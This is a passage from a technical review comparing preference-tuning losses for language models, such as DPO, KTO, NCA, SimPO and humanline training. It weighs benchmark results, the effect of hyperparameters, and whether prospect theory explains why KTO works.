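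Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on correcting drift in the average score of each prompt's answers. This drift doesn't change which answer ranks higher, and it doesn't affect pairwise losses.

Suppose the implicit rewards of a preferred and a rejected answer are 5 and 3. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, each with a force of 0.12, so the gap widens. NCA pushes the preferred answer down with a force of 0.49 and the rejected one down with 0.48, so almost all of its effect is to lower both answers together. Chen and colleagues added this control over the level of the rewards to keep preferred answers likely.

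The explanation also predicts that the gap between the two forms should be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough spare capacity to make the correction, and on a task far beyond the model, neither form performs well. This prediction fits the results for summaries and for the 3B and 8B chat models. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that experiments with tiny neural networks and an artificial bias for half of the prompts also support the explanation.

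However, NCA has little control over the average score at its best settings. On the 8B chat model, the best β for NCA was 0.0003. If training has lowered the log-ratios of both answers to −300, their implicit rewards are only −0.09. NCA then pushes the preferred answer up with a weight of 0.28 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.24, which is nearly as balanced as DPO. Correcting the average score would make up a large part of NCA's update only if the log-ratios reached the thousands in magnitude.

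At these settings, DPO and NCA differ more in how they treat pairs the model already gets right. DPO did best at β = 0.003, where a gap of 300 between the log-ratios reduces its weight on a pair from 0.50 to 0.29, so training shifts toward harder pairs. For NCA at β = 0.0003, a rejected answer with a log-ratio of −300 still receives a downward push of 0.24, almost the same as at the start. This is consistent with the part of the explanation about pointwise losses continuing to train on easy pairs, but it does not involve a drifting average.

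The range of learning rates tested may also have affected the results. NCA did best at the lowest rate in all three Llama set-ups and on Qwen 14B, so an even lower rate might have improved its scores. DPO did best at the highest rate on the 3B and 8B chat models, so a higher rate might have improved its scores too.

The study leaves out KTO but includes APO-Zero, a closely related method. With the reference point fixed at zero and both weights equal to 1, KTO's loss on a split pair is 1 − σ(r_θ(x, y_w)) + σ(r_θ(x, y_l)), which is the APO-Zero loss plus a constant. Hugging Face's KTO trainer also offers APO-Zero for single answers. APO-Zero had the highest win rate on summaries, though not by a meaningful margin, and finished 1.7 points behind DPO on chat and about 2 points behind on mathematics. Ordinary KTO might do better because its estimated reference point can follow an upward drift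 in the model's average log-ratio.

### NCA and DPO on mathematics

NCA's inventors found its largest lead over DPO on reasoning, where it scored 10 points higher on a 7B model using the UltraInteract dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 52,864 mathematics pairs from the same dataset and found DPO ahead by 1.6 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.0 points on the 14B version.

Poor settings for DPO may not explain the earlier result. On Qwen 7B, the search found that DPO worked best with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same settings that Chen and colleagues had used for both methods. The best β for NCA was 0.001, a hundredth of theirs. The best settings vary from model to model, but at least on Qwen, using their settings for both methods would have favoured DPO.

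A more likely reason is that Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on worked solutions from UltraInteract before preference tuning, so NCA could not gain by substituting for this fine-tuning, as it may have done on the inventors' 7B model. But this does not explain DPO's losses on the inventors' 8×7B model, and DPO may also harm Qwen models less than Mistral models.

DPO was ahead of NCA in both chat and reasoning, so these results give no sign that reasoning favours NCA. The two forms of loss differed on the 14B mathematics model much as they had on the 8B chat model. The study did not include programming, where the inventors' own results were mixed.

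### KTO and DPO from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested KTO and several other methods on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. All the models had already learned to follow instructions. They then trained on pairs that models had generated for the GSM8K training problems, except that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the dataset's own solutions. SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled new answers as it went. The scores are accuracies on the GSM8K test:

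| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

KTO matched DPO on the 0.5B model, scored slightly higher at 1.5B and 3B, and scored 3.6 points lower at 7B. With 1,319 test problems, the gap at 7B is about 2.4 standard errors. The standard error accounts for the choice of problems but not for differences between training runs, which can be large. For example, two DPO runs on the 3B model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 13.5-point lead on GSM8K that KTO's inventors reported did not appear at any size, although they trained on UltraFeedback, which covers much more than mathematics.

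In a second experiment on the 1.5B model, Li ran DPO and 19 alternatives five times each. KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Li concludes that none of the alternatives improves on DPO and that the choice of loss changes results by only about 1 point. The test was too weak to support so firm a conclusion, because after correction for 19 comparisons, KTO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as significantly better. The preference losses also span 5.6 points at 7B, well above Li's estimate of 1 point.

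Li stresses SimPO's move from last place to first as models grow. Most of that reversal seems to come from how the answers are formatted. The main score counts a solution only if it ends in the expected form. Under a more lenient rule that looks for the number anywhere, SimPO's score at 7B falls 4.9 points to about 80.9% and SFT's rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6. The same problem is extreme in the 3B model, which before training found the right number for 62.9% of the problems but wrote it in the expected form for only 10.7%.

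SimPO's settings also make its results hard to interpret. Li set the required margin to five times β. With that margin, SimPO gives a pair more than half its full weight until the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as the rejected answer's. For chat, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 times β, which they say SimPO's inventors recommend and which lowers that factor to 1.6. For mathematics, they chose a β of 20 after a search, whereas Li used 0.1 for every preference method. A poor result for SimPO on the small models may therefore be due more to these settings than to the loss.

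### How settings and benchmarks change the ranking

The choice of β can matter more than the choice of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to ASFT, which originally had none, and tuning it raised the win rate on summaries by 43.4 points. The same change raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points. With β left at its implicit value of 1, ASFT would have seemed to fail on this task, but with tuning it came within a few points of the other methods.

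The usual defaults can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. In their tests of SLIME, Afanasyev and Iov trained DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on every model, including Llama 3.2 3B trained on UltraFeedback. For that model and dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues selected a β one-tenth as large and a learning rate twice as high in their search. The two studies prepared the model differently before preference tuning, so the best settings may differ too. Even so, beating DPO at its default settings is not enough to establish that a new method beats a tuned DPO.

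KTO's ranking may depend on the learning rate, as the density-ratio experiments suggested. Li used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every method, well below the rate that KTO's inventors recommend, so KTO may have been at a disadvantage.

Correcting for answer length can change which method wins, even when the training stays the same. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO beat ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 20.0% to 17.8%, but ORPO led by 24.1% to 23.4% after the benchmark's correction for length. Neither gap is large compared with its margin of error.

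The amount of supervised fine-tuning also matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much of a large chat dataset they used for it. ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO with only 3% of the data, but both beat it with more. Every loss reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score with between 5% and 10% of the data.

Results can also differ between benchmarks in the same subject. With Qwen 14B, NCA and DPO scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 86.9% and 87.3%, and Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, scored highest. On the harder MATH500, DPO scored 54.7% and NCA 50.3%. Testing only on GSM8K would have shown no clear difference between pairwise and pointwise losses at that model size.

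The differences may also disappear outside the training data. Li's 1.5B models, trained on GSM8K problems, differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points, less than one standard error, on the harder MATH benchmark. Their averages on three general reasoning tests were also within half a point of each other.

### KTO and DPO on unfamiliar material

Developers often have preferences for one kind of request and need a model that handles another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They started from base models and varied the data for the supervised stage. GPT-5-nano compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. These are the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on news:

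| Supervised stage | Preference data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reddit | – | 58.1% | 41.0% | – |
| Reddit | Reddit | 36.1% | 38.3% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 57.3% | 68.5% | 55.4% | 60.7% |
| News | Reddit | 54.9% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 63.1% |
| News, written by a larger model | News, preferring the larger model's summaries | 83.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 80.2% |

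KTO led DPO by 13 points when the supervised stage used only Reddit summaries. Adding news summaries to that stage put DPO ahead by 13 points. Without a supervised stage, DPO led by 17 points, although KTO's inventors had found that KTO does best without one. Their tests used prompts like those in training, so the two findings need not conflict.

In the last row, a larger model wrote the preferred summaries, and the rejected ones came from the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries did as well as KTO and better than DPO, so the preference stage added nothing. The source of the summaries affected the results much more than the choice of loss did.

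The base model can also change whether DPO or KTO scores higher. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers to engineering questions from Reddit and tested them on similar questions. After a supervised stage on the same subject, DPO led KTO by 64.0% to 61.0% on Llama, but KTO led by 62.7% to 60.0% on OLMo-3-7B. When the supervised stage also included cooking questions, KTO led on Llama and DPO led on OLMo. In the question-answering tests, the judge agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so gaps of 3 points could easily be noise.

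### When the model writes its own training answers

All the comparisons of DPO, KTO and NCA so far used fixed sets of answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to online training.

There are reasons to expect different results with freshly sampled answers. A developer could use them to estimate KTO's reference point directly instead of from mismatched answers. Answers sampled at the start of training would also meet NCA's assumption that the reference model wrote them.

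*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025), is the broadest comparison that includes online training. They tested 17 methods, including KTO, in more than 3,500 training runs. For each method, they tried three values of each of three settings, chosen after talking to the method's inventors. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding to the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts of Anthropic-HH.

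DPO and IPO finished in the leading group, but KTO did not. Spangher and colleagues did not test NCA. The leading group also included two reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and a method that trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

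The ranking is less reliable than the number of runs suggests. All the models had only 2 billion parameters. The judge, another Gemma model, compared answers to 200 prompts per method, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, they would make real differences look smaller, and a method that truly won 70% of comparisons would appear to win 58%.

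In Li's experiment, online training made a larger difference than the choice between DPO and KTO. SGRPO, an online method based on GRPO, scored 58.0% on the 1.5B model, compared with 51.2% for KTO and 49.1% for DPO. SGRPO took about six times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. On the 0.5B model, where correct solutions are rarer, it did slightly worse than DPO and KTO. Its advantage on the larger model may come partly from better feedback, since it could score each new answer as it was generated.

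Online methods can also fail because of implementation details. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on the same 1.5B model. One evaluated whole answers instead of single tokens, and the other broke down during training. But in the news-summary experiment, GRPO's win rate varied the least across the three supervised stages that used existing summaries, by about 4 points, compared with 5 for KTO and 30 for DPO.

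The two sets of results suggest that a developer with a reliable way to score new answers may gain more from online training than from replacing DPO with KTO. Neither set shows how DPO, KTO and NCA would rank if all three were trained on answers from the current model.

### Use in current training

Reinforcement learning has become a serious alternative to all of these losses for tasks with checkable answers. Li cites DeepSeek-R1, which showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning could produce sophisticated reasoning without preference pairs. Preference tuning still follows supervised fine-tuning in many training pipelines, and GRPO and DPO are both common baselines in recent research.

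KTO remains easy to use. Hugging Face still maintains its KTO trainer, which now also handles models that call external tools and models that process images. The trainer automatically splits a dataset of pairs into good and bad answers. According to the documentation, some users have trained successfully on only good answers or only bad ones. This software support does not show how many developers choose KTO.

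### Comparisons and their winners

The table lists the main comparisons by researchers who did not invent KTO or NCA. It includes the one by Guo, Li and Chen, who had an interest in promoting their own method, PRO.

| Comparison | Task and model | Tuning | Winner | DPO against KTO or NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Summaries, Llama 3B | Search for each loss | None clear | Level with NCA |
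| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Chat, Llama 8B | Search for each loss | SimPO, closely followed by ORPO | 3.9 points ahead of NCA |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen 7B and 14B | Search for each loss | DPO, level with ORPO at 14B | 1.6 and 2.0 points ahead of NCA |
| Li | GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | Same settings for all | SGRPO (online) | Level with KTO |
| Li | GSM8K, Qwen 7B | Same settings for all | SimPO, mainly through formatting | 3.6 points ahead of KTO |
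| Karouzos and colleagues | News summaries, Llama 8B | Five combinations of training data | SFT on a larger model's summaries | From 17 points ahead of KTO to 13 behind |
| Spangher and colleagues | Summaries and chat, Gemma 2B | Search for each method | A group including DPO, IPO and GRPO | DPO (online) in the leading group, KTO outside it |
| Guo, Li and Chen | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | Best β for each method | PRO | About 1 point ahead of both |

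## Does prospect theory explain why KTO works?

Prospect theory led Ethayarajh and colleagues to a useful loss, but there is little evidence that the loss works because it resembles human psychology. In their experiments, KTO did best with a value function that flattens at both ends. Prospect theory predicts this shape, but one could also choose it simply to limit the influence of wrong labels. The weights that worked best for good and bad answers showed no loss aversion, which is the theory's best-known feature.

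### Human-aware losses against other losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that methods such as DPO succeed partly because they are human-aware losses (HALOs), which measure a log-ratio relative to a reference point. To test this, they compared two HALOs with two non-HALO methods on the same seven Pythia and Llama models they used to compare KTO with DPO.

The HALOs were DPO and an offline version of PPO. One alternative was conditional supervised fine-tuning, which marks each training answer as good or bad and later asks the model for an answer of the good kind. The other was Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which adds a fine-tuning term to

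max(0, δ − log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x))).

This expression stops pushing the two answers apart once the preferred one is more likely by a fixed margin δ. Both alternatives fail the quick test for HALOs, and so does ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The HALOs matched or beat the alternatives at every size, but the differences were significant only for Llama 13B and 30B. Only HALO-trained models of those two sizes won at least half of their comparisons with the dataset's answers, as judged by GPT-4.

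Four methods are too few to isolate one property. DPO and offline PPO also share a reference model that limits drift. Conditional fine-tuning has no reference model, and it trains the model to write bad answers, though only after the "bad" marker. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that HALOs cannot be called categorically better.

Later comparisons weaken the claim further. IPO is not a HALO, and neither are SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model. In the tuned chat comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO tied with DPO, while SimPO and ORPO scored about 2 points higher. In the KTO paper's UltraFeedback experiment, ORPO averaged 35.7 over six tests and DPO 36.1.

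The definition of a HALO also covers losses with no psychological origin, such as the plain classifier from which BCO starts. Its loss is −log σ(r_θ) for a good answer and −log σ(−r_θ) for a bad one. This fits the definition with v(z) = log σ(z) and a = −1 for good answers, and v(z) = −log σ(−z), which also rises with z, and a = 1 for bad answers. The reference point must be zero, which can be achieved by mixing the two models, as in the proof for PPO-Clip.

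### Rewards of +1 and −1

For the offline version of PPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues used the fixed dataset and assigned a reward of +1 to every preferred answer and −1 to every rejected one, instead of scoring new answers with a reward model. To keep training stable, they never updated the old model in PPO's probability ratio, let the ratio range from 0.25 to 4 instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2 or so, and added a drift penalty.

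This simple method did as well as DPO on every model except Llama 30B, where it was significantly worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a loss with the right inductive biases may need neither a learned reward nor preference data. The result encouraged them to design KTO as an alternative to offline PPO, which was unstable and sensitive to its hyperparameters.

The ties with DPO are limited evidence that offline PPO performs as well, because the smaller models gained almost nothing from preference tuning. At the two sizes where tuning clearly helped, offline PPO tied once and lost once. The +1 and −1 rewards also came from preference pairs, so the experiment shows that a crude use of preferences can work, but not that training can work without them.

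The success of offline PPO is also poor evidence for the S-shaped curve, because PPO's value function has a different shape.

### Changing KTO's value function

A more direct test changes one part of KTO at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with several altered versions of the loss:

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six tests |
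|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| No reference point (z0 = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Concave (log σ in place of σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| Risk-neutral (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |

Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. If the GSM8K test had 200 questions, as seems likely from the scores, the GSM8K drop is less than one standard error. Without the reference point, KTO kept 70% of its lead over DPO on GSM8K and 58% on BIG-Bench Hard. The reference point is central to prospect theory, but removing it made the smallest difference of the three changes to the value function.

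The concave version uses the same logarithm as DPO, so badly misjudged answers keep their influence. It lost 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, and its scores were within 2.5 points of DPO's on all six tests. In this experiment, most of KTO's lead seems to come from the shape of the curve. Splitting the pairs and estimating a reference point contributed little on their own.

This is the best evidence for the prospect-theoretic account, because in prospect theory people become less sensitive to losses as the losses grow. However, each version had only one training run, and the finding may not generalise. BCO keeps the logarithm. It beat KTO in Jung and colleagues' tests but lost to it on AlpacaEval in Higuchi and Suzuki's tests.

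The risk-neutral version of KTO, whose value function is a straight line, lost 11.5 points on GSM8K and fell from 52.6 to 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. With a straight line, the loss has no lower limit, so it can keep falling as the model makes bad answers less likely. Many bounded curves would prevent this, whether or not they resemble human judgement. The model still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so it can't have lost all its abilities.

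The version of KTO without a reference model saves memory by treating every possible answer as equally likely before training. It needed a λ_D of 1.75 and was more sensitive to that setting than standard KTO. It is not a HALO, because its value depends on the model even before training changes anything. It still averaged 2.7 points more than DPO, which is a HALO.

### What Theorem 4.2 depends on

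Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why fitting preferences may fail to maximise value. Theorem 4.2 states that a prompt-dependent shift in the rewards, which leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences and the optimal model unchanged, can still change how much people value the answers, if value is

σ(β·(r(x, y) − z0(x)))

and z0 stays fixed. The proof adds a positive constant to every reward. Since σ always rises, every value rises too.

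In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, β = 1 and an average reward of 1.4 as the reference point, the values are σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65 and σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. If both rewards rise by 3 and the reference point stays at 1.4, the values become 0.97 and 0.93. The predicted preference for the better answer is 0.73 in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from preferences alone whether people find the answers mediocre or excellent.

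The theorem depends entirely on the fixed reference point. In the definition of a HALO, the reference point is the average reward of answers to the same prompt. Raising every reward by 3 then raises the reference point to 4.4, and the values return to 0.65 and 0.40. A fixed reference point makes sense if people compare each answer with an outside standard, such as another assistant they have used, but KTO contains no such standard. Its loss uses log-ratios, and both sets of rewards lead to the same optimal model with the same log-ratios.

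Labels could supply the missing information about how good the answers are overall, because people with a fixed standard would call more answers good if all the answers improved. But the results that the theorem is supposed to explain come from preference pairs, each split into one answer labeled good and one labeled bad, which gave KTO no more information than DPO about overall quality.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human raters (10.8 points) than with GPT-4 as judge (5.2 points). If the two comparisons are treated as independent, the difference between these leads is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

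### Explanations without psychology

Prospect theory describes how people value outcomes they can see, such as sums of money, but KTO applies the value function to a log-ratio, which readers never see. If an answer's log-ratio rises from 0 to 12 during training while z0 rises from 0 to 2, its value in KTO at β = 0.1 rises from 0.50 to 0.73, even though neither the text nor how much a reader would like it has changed. The log-ratio matches the answer's true reward, apart from a shift and a scale, only once the model is optimal.

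The value function may be wrong even for outcomes that people do see. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from one that describes how people judge text. They leave to future work the question of which functions and reference points describe those judgements, and how these vary between people and subject areas.

The KTO paper's definition of a human-aware loss does not require an S-shaped value curve, partly because a minority of people avoid risk in both gains and losses. DPO's concave curve therefore also qualifies. If both curves fit the theory, it cannot by itself explain why one did better.

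KTO's loss can also be derived from classification alone, without any psychology. Suppose a classifier labels an answer good with probability σ(β·(log-ratio − z0)). It mislabels a good answer with probability 1 − σ(β·(log-ratio − z0)) and a bad answer with probability σ(β·(log-ratio − z0)). These are the losses that KTO assigns when both weights equal 1, so standard KTO minimises the expected share of answers that the classifier mislabels.

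This derivation also explains why the flat ends might help. No answer can add more than 1 to the total, so a few wrong labels cannot dominate training, whereas DPO's logarithm has no upper limit. Nishimori and colleagues used the same curve on pairs, and their results fit this explanation.

If the curve helps by resisting wrong labels, KTO's lead over the concave version should shrink on carefully checked data. If it helps by matching human perception, the lead should remain on such data and be largest when people judge the answers. The published ablations cannot distinguish these explanations because they used UltraFeedback's labels unchanged. The largest gains were in mathematics and reasoning, where answers are right or wrong regardless of how people perceive them.

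### How loss-averse are people?

Loss aversion has by far the weakest connection to KTO's success. Both weights are 1 by default, and the recommended range favours good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested other weights on UltraFeedback, where splitting the pairs gives equal numbers of good and bad answers:

| Weight of a bad answer relative to a good one | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
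| 2 (λ_D = 0.5) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 (λ_D = 0.75) | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 (λ_D = 1.33) | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 (λ_D = 2) | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both tests. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points, although this setting was the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion of 2.25. Mild loss aversion lowered scores less than an equivalent preference for good answers, even though only the preference for good answers is within the recommended range.

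KTO assigns these weights by label, so they only approximate loss aversion. A closer imitation would give a desirable answer more weight below the reference point than above it. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention such a scheme but leave it to future work.

The strength of people's loss aversion is also uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman's small experiment used hypothetical choices. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, a person with a coefficient of 1.955 would need a possible gain of about $214, instead of $251, to accept an even chance of losing $100.

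Estimates of loss aversion vary widely. The working-paper version of *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 1.69, with about 94% of estimates above 1. Of two earlier meta-analyses, one covered consumers' choices between brands and arrived at 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between the estimates. The other reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles on gambles and arrived at 1.31. At 1.31, a gain of about $136 would offset the possible loss of $100. Some of the variation comes from differences in method, because the loss-aversion coefficient can be estimated only from gambles that combine a gain with a loss. When all outcomes are losses, the coefficient multiplies every value equally and cancels out.

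Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion is a general trait. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists still believe in it "despite evidence to the contrary". Gal's doubts began with a well-known experiment in which people who own a mug demand more for it than others would pay. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), he obtained the usual result in 2003 but noticed that most participants did not care much about the mugs. He began to suspect that the result came from inertia, a reluctance to trade in either direction, rather than a special dislike of losses. Ert and Erev wrote in 2013 that losses seem to weigh more than gains in some settings but not in others.

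In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) agree that loss aversion is less universal than most researchers assume, but they think Gal and Rucker underrate the best evidence for it, such as people's refusal of gambles with very favourable odds.

Other parts of prospect theory have held up better. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated most of the original 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and 12 of 13 theoretical contrasts, although the effects were often smaller. The contrasts included the tendencies to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses, and to overweight small probabilities. The study did not measure how much more a loss matters than an equal gain.

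KTO keeps the curvature of prospect theory's value function, which is better supported than loss aversion, and drops loss aversion by default. The dispute over loss aversion therefore does not undermine the method. But the replications of prospect theory tested choices about money, so they are not evidence that the same curve suits the log-ratios KTO uses as rewards.

### Adding probability weighting

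KTO also leaves out probability weighting. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses it to explain why online training usually beats offline training. Muennighoff and Ethayarajh also helped develop KTO.

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weighting function w applies to cumulative probabilities. For a gain, this means the chance of an outcome at least as good. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6, and otherwise loses money. The chance of at least $100 is 0.2, and the chance of at least $50 is 0.8. With the median γ of 0.61, w(0.2) ≈ 0.26 and w(0.8) ≈ 0.61. The extreme gain of $100 therefore gets a weight of 0.26, which is more than its probability of 0.2. The moderate gain of $50 gets the difference, 0.35, which is much less than its probability of 0.6.

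Liu and colleagues treat an answer's log-ratio as the outcome, so the extreme outcomes are answers that training has made much more or less likely. Nobody can measure perceived probabilities over so many possible texts, so the researchers assume that people distort the probabilities of such answers in the same way as those of monetary outcomes.

Let ω be the perceived distribution and Q the distribution that supplies the training answers. Liu and colleagues prove that using Q instead of ω changes the estimated value by at most

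max|v|·√(2·KL(ω ‖ Q)).

Training answers should therefore come from a distribution close to the perceived one. The current model's own answers come closer, they argue, than answers from a much better or much worse model, because perceived probabilities are a distortion of the current model's real probabilities.

The inequality limits the error but does not prove that online answers are closer to the perceived distribution. Liu and colleagues rely on a sketch of what the distributions typically look like for that step. The proof also requires a bounded value function, which KTO's logistic curve satisfies but Tversky and Kahneman's power curve does not.

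### Is clipping a form of human perception?

To imitate the perceived distribution with answers from any source, Liu and colleagues start from rejection sampling. This technique draws samples from one distribution and discards some at random, so that the rest follow another. For each token, they compute the ratio ρ of its probability under the trained model to that under the reference model, and reject the token if

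ρ < M·B.

M is an upper bound on ρ, and B is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from Beta(γ, 1), where γ is the weighting function's parameter. Tokens that have become more likely are therefore more likely to stay.

The practical version, humanline sampling, also applies a random test to 1/ρ to reject tokens whose probability has risen too much. Rejected tokens stay in the text so that it still makes sense, but they do not contribute to the update.

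PPO and GRPO both clip ρ to a range around 1, originally to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues show that this is a limiting case of humanline sampling. If the Beta distributions become so narrow that they always return their means, the random thresholds turn into fixed ones, and the sampler accepts a token only when

ε_P ≤ ρ ≤ ε_R.

Setting ε_P = 1 − ε and ε_R = 1 + ε gives the clipping range of PPO and GRPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that both methods already model human perception to some extent.

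The algebra is sound. In the original rule, the first parameter of the Beta distribution is γ, which is at most 1, and the second is 1, but the proof lets both parameters grow without limit to obtain fixed thresholds. The resulting range no longer depends on the γ that describes people, and any threshold would fit the proof equally well.

The original rule is also an approximation. It uses p^γ as the perceived probability of an answer with probability p, which is roughly right only if almost no probability lies on more extreme answers. For an answer in the middle of the range, much of the probability lies on more extreme answers, so its weight is roughly proportional to p instead.

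### Two changes to training

Developers can create a humanline variant of any loss with a reference model, such as DPO, KTO or GRPO, but not of SimPO.

- **Syncing.** Every k steps, training replaces the reference model with the trained model as it was just before the latest update.
- **Clipping.** Training limits ρ for every token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it. These limits correspond to log-ratios of −1.5 and 1.5.

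With k = 1, log-ratios measure only the effect of the last update, so they should stay fairly close to zero, where KTO's curve is almost straight and every answer has nearly the same influence. Syncing therefore removes most of the effect of the S-shape KTO took from prospect theory. It also removes the anchor to the original model, so training can move the model much further from it in total, though clipping still limits each token's influence on a step.

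Syncing produced most of the improvement in the experiments. Without it, results were as poor as with ordinary offline training. Syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing every step. Clipping was necessary to close the rest of the gap with online training. Random humanline sampling, which is closer to the theory, did no better than fixed limits and was less stable.

### Results on instructions and mathematics

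Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The offline data contained existing answers, while the online versions sampled eight new answers per prompt and used the best and worst according to a reward model. The same reward model had labelled the offline data. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the uncorrected rates in parentheses:

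| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% (16.1%) | 24.8% (20.2%) | 25.0% (23.0%) | 26.8% (23.6%) |
| KTO | 17.4% (14.1%) | 22.2% (14.7%) | 22.5% (19.5%) | 22.8% (18.8%) |
| GRPO | 15.5% (12.6%) | 25.2% (18.1%) | 25.1% (18.8%) | 26.1% (21.6%) |

After the length correction, the offline humanline variants matched online training for all three losses. GRPO gained the most, and its offline humanline variant trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

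The results are weaker without the length correction. The humanline changes raised KTO's uncorrected win rate by only 0.6 points, which left it almost 5 points behind online training. KTO's answers had become about 15% shorter, so much of its corrected gain comes from the length correction. When the training answers came from Gemma-2 9B instead, KTO's uncorrected win rate rose by 5 points and its answers did not get shorter.

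KTO did not beat DPO in any column, although these experiments used the learning rate that KTO's inventors recommend for offline training. The KTO weights were λ_D = 1.1 and λ_U = 1, so good answers again counted slightly more than bad ones.

The method also depends on the quality of the data. Liu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma-2 27B Instruct with DPO on answers from two smaller models:

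| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 35.5% |
| Offline, humanline, answers from Llama-3 8B | 56.3% | 44.5% |
| Offline, humanline, answers from Gemma-2 9B | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Online | 66.5% | 74.2% |

Only training on answers from the related Gemma model matched online training, and only after the length correction. Liu and colleagues found that developers can predict how well a set of answers will work from the probability that the reference model assigns to them before training. Results were significantly worse on the quarter of the data with the least likely answers, whose tokens had an average log-probability between −1.03 and −0.36 (typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%). Humanline training therefore works best on answers that the model might have generated itself, which limits the claim that the source of the data does not matter.

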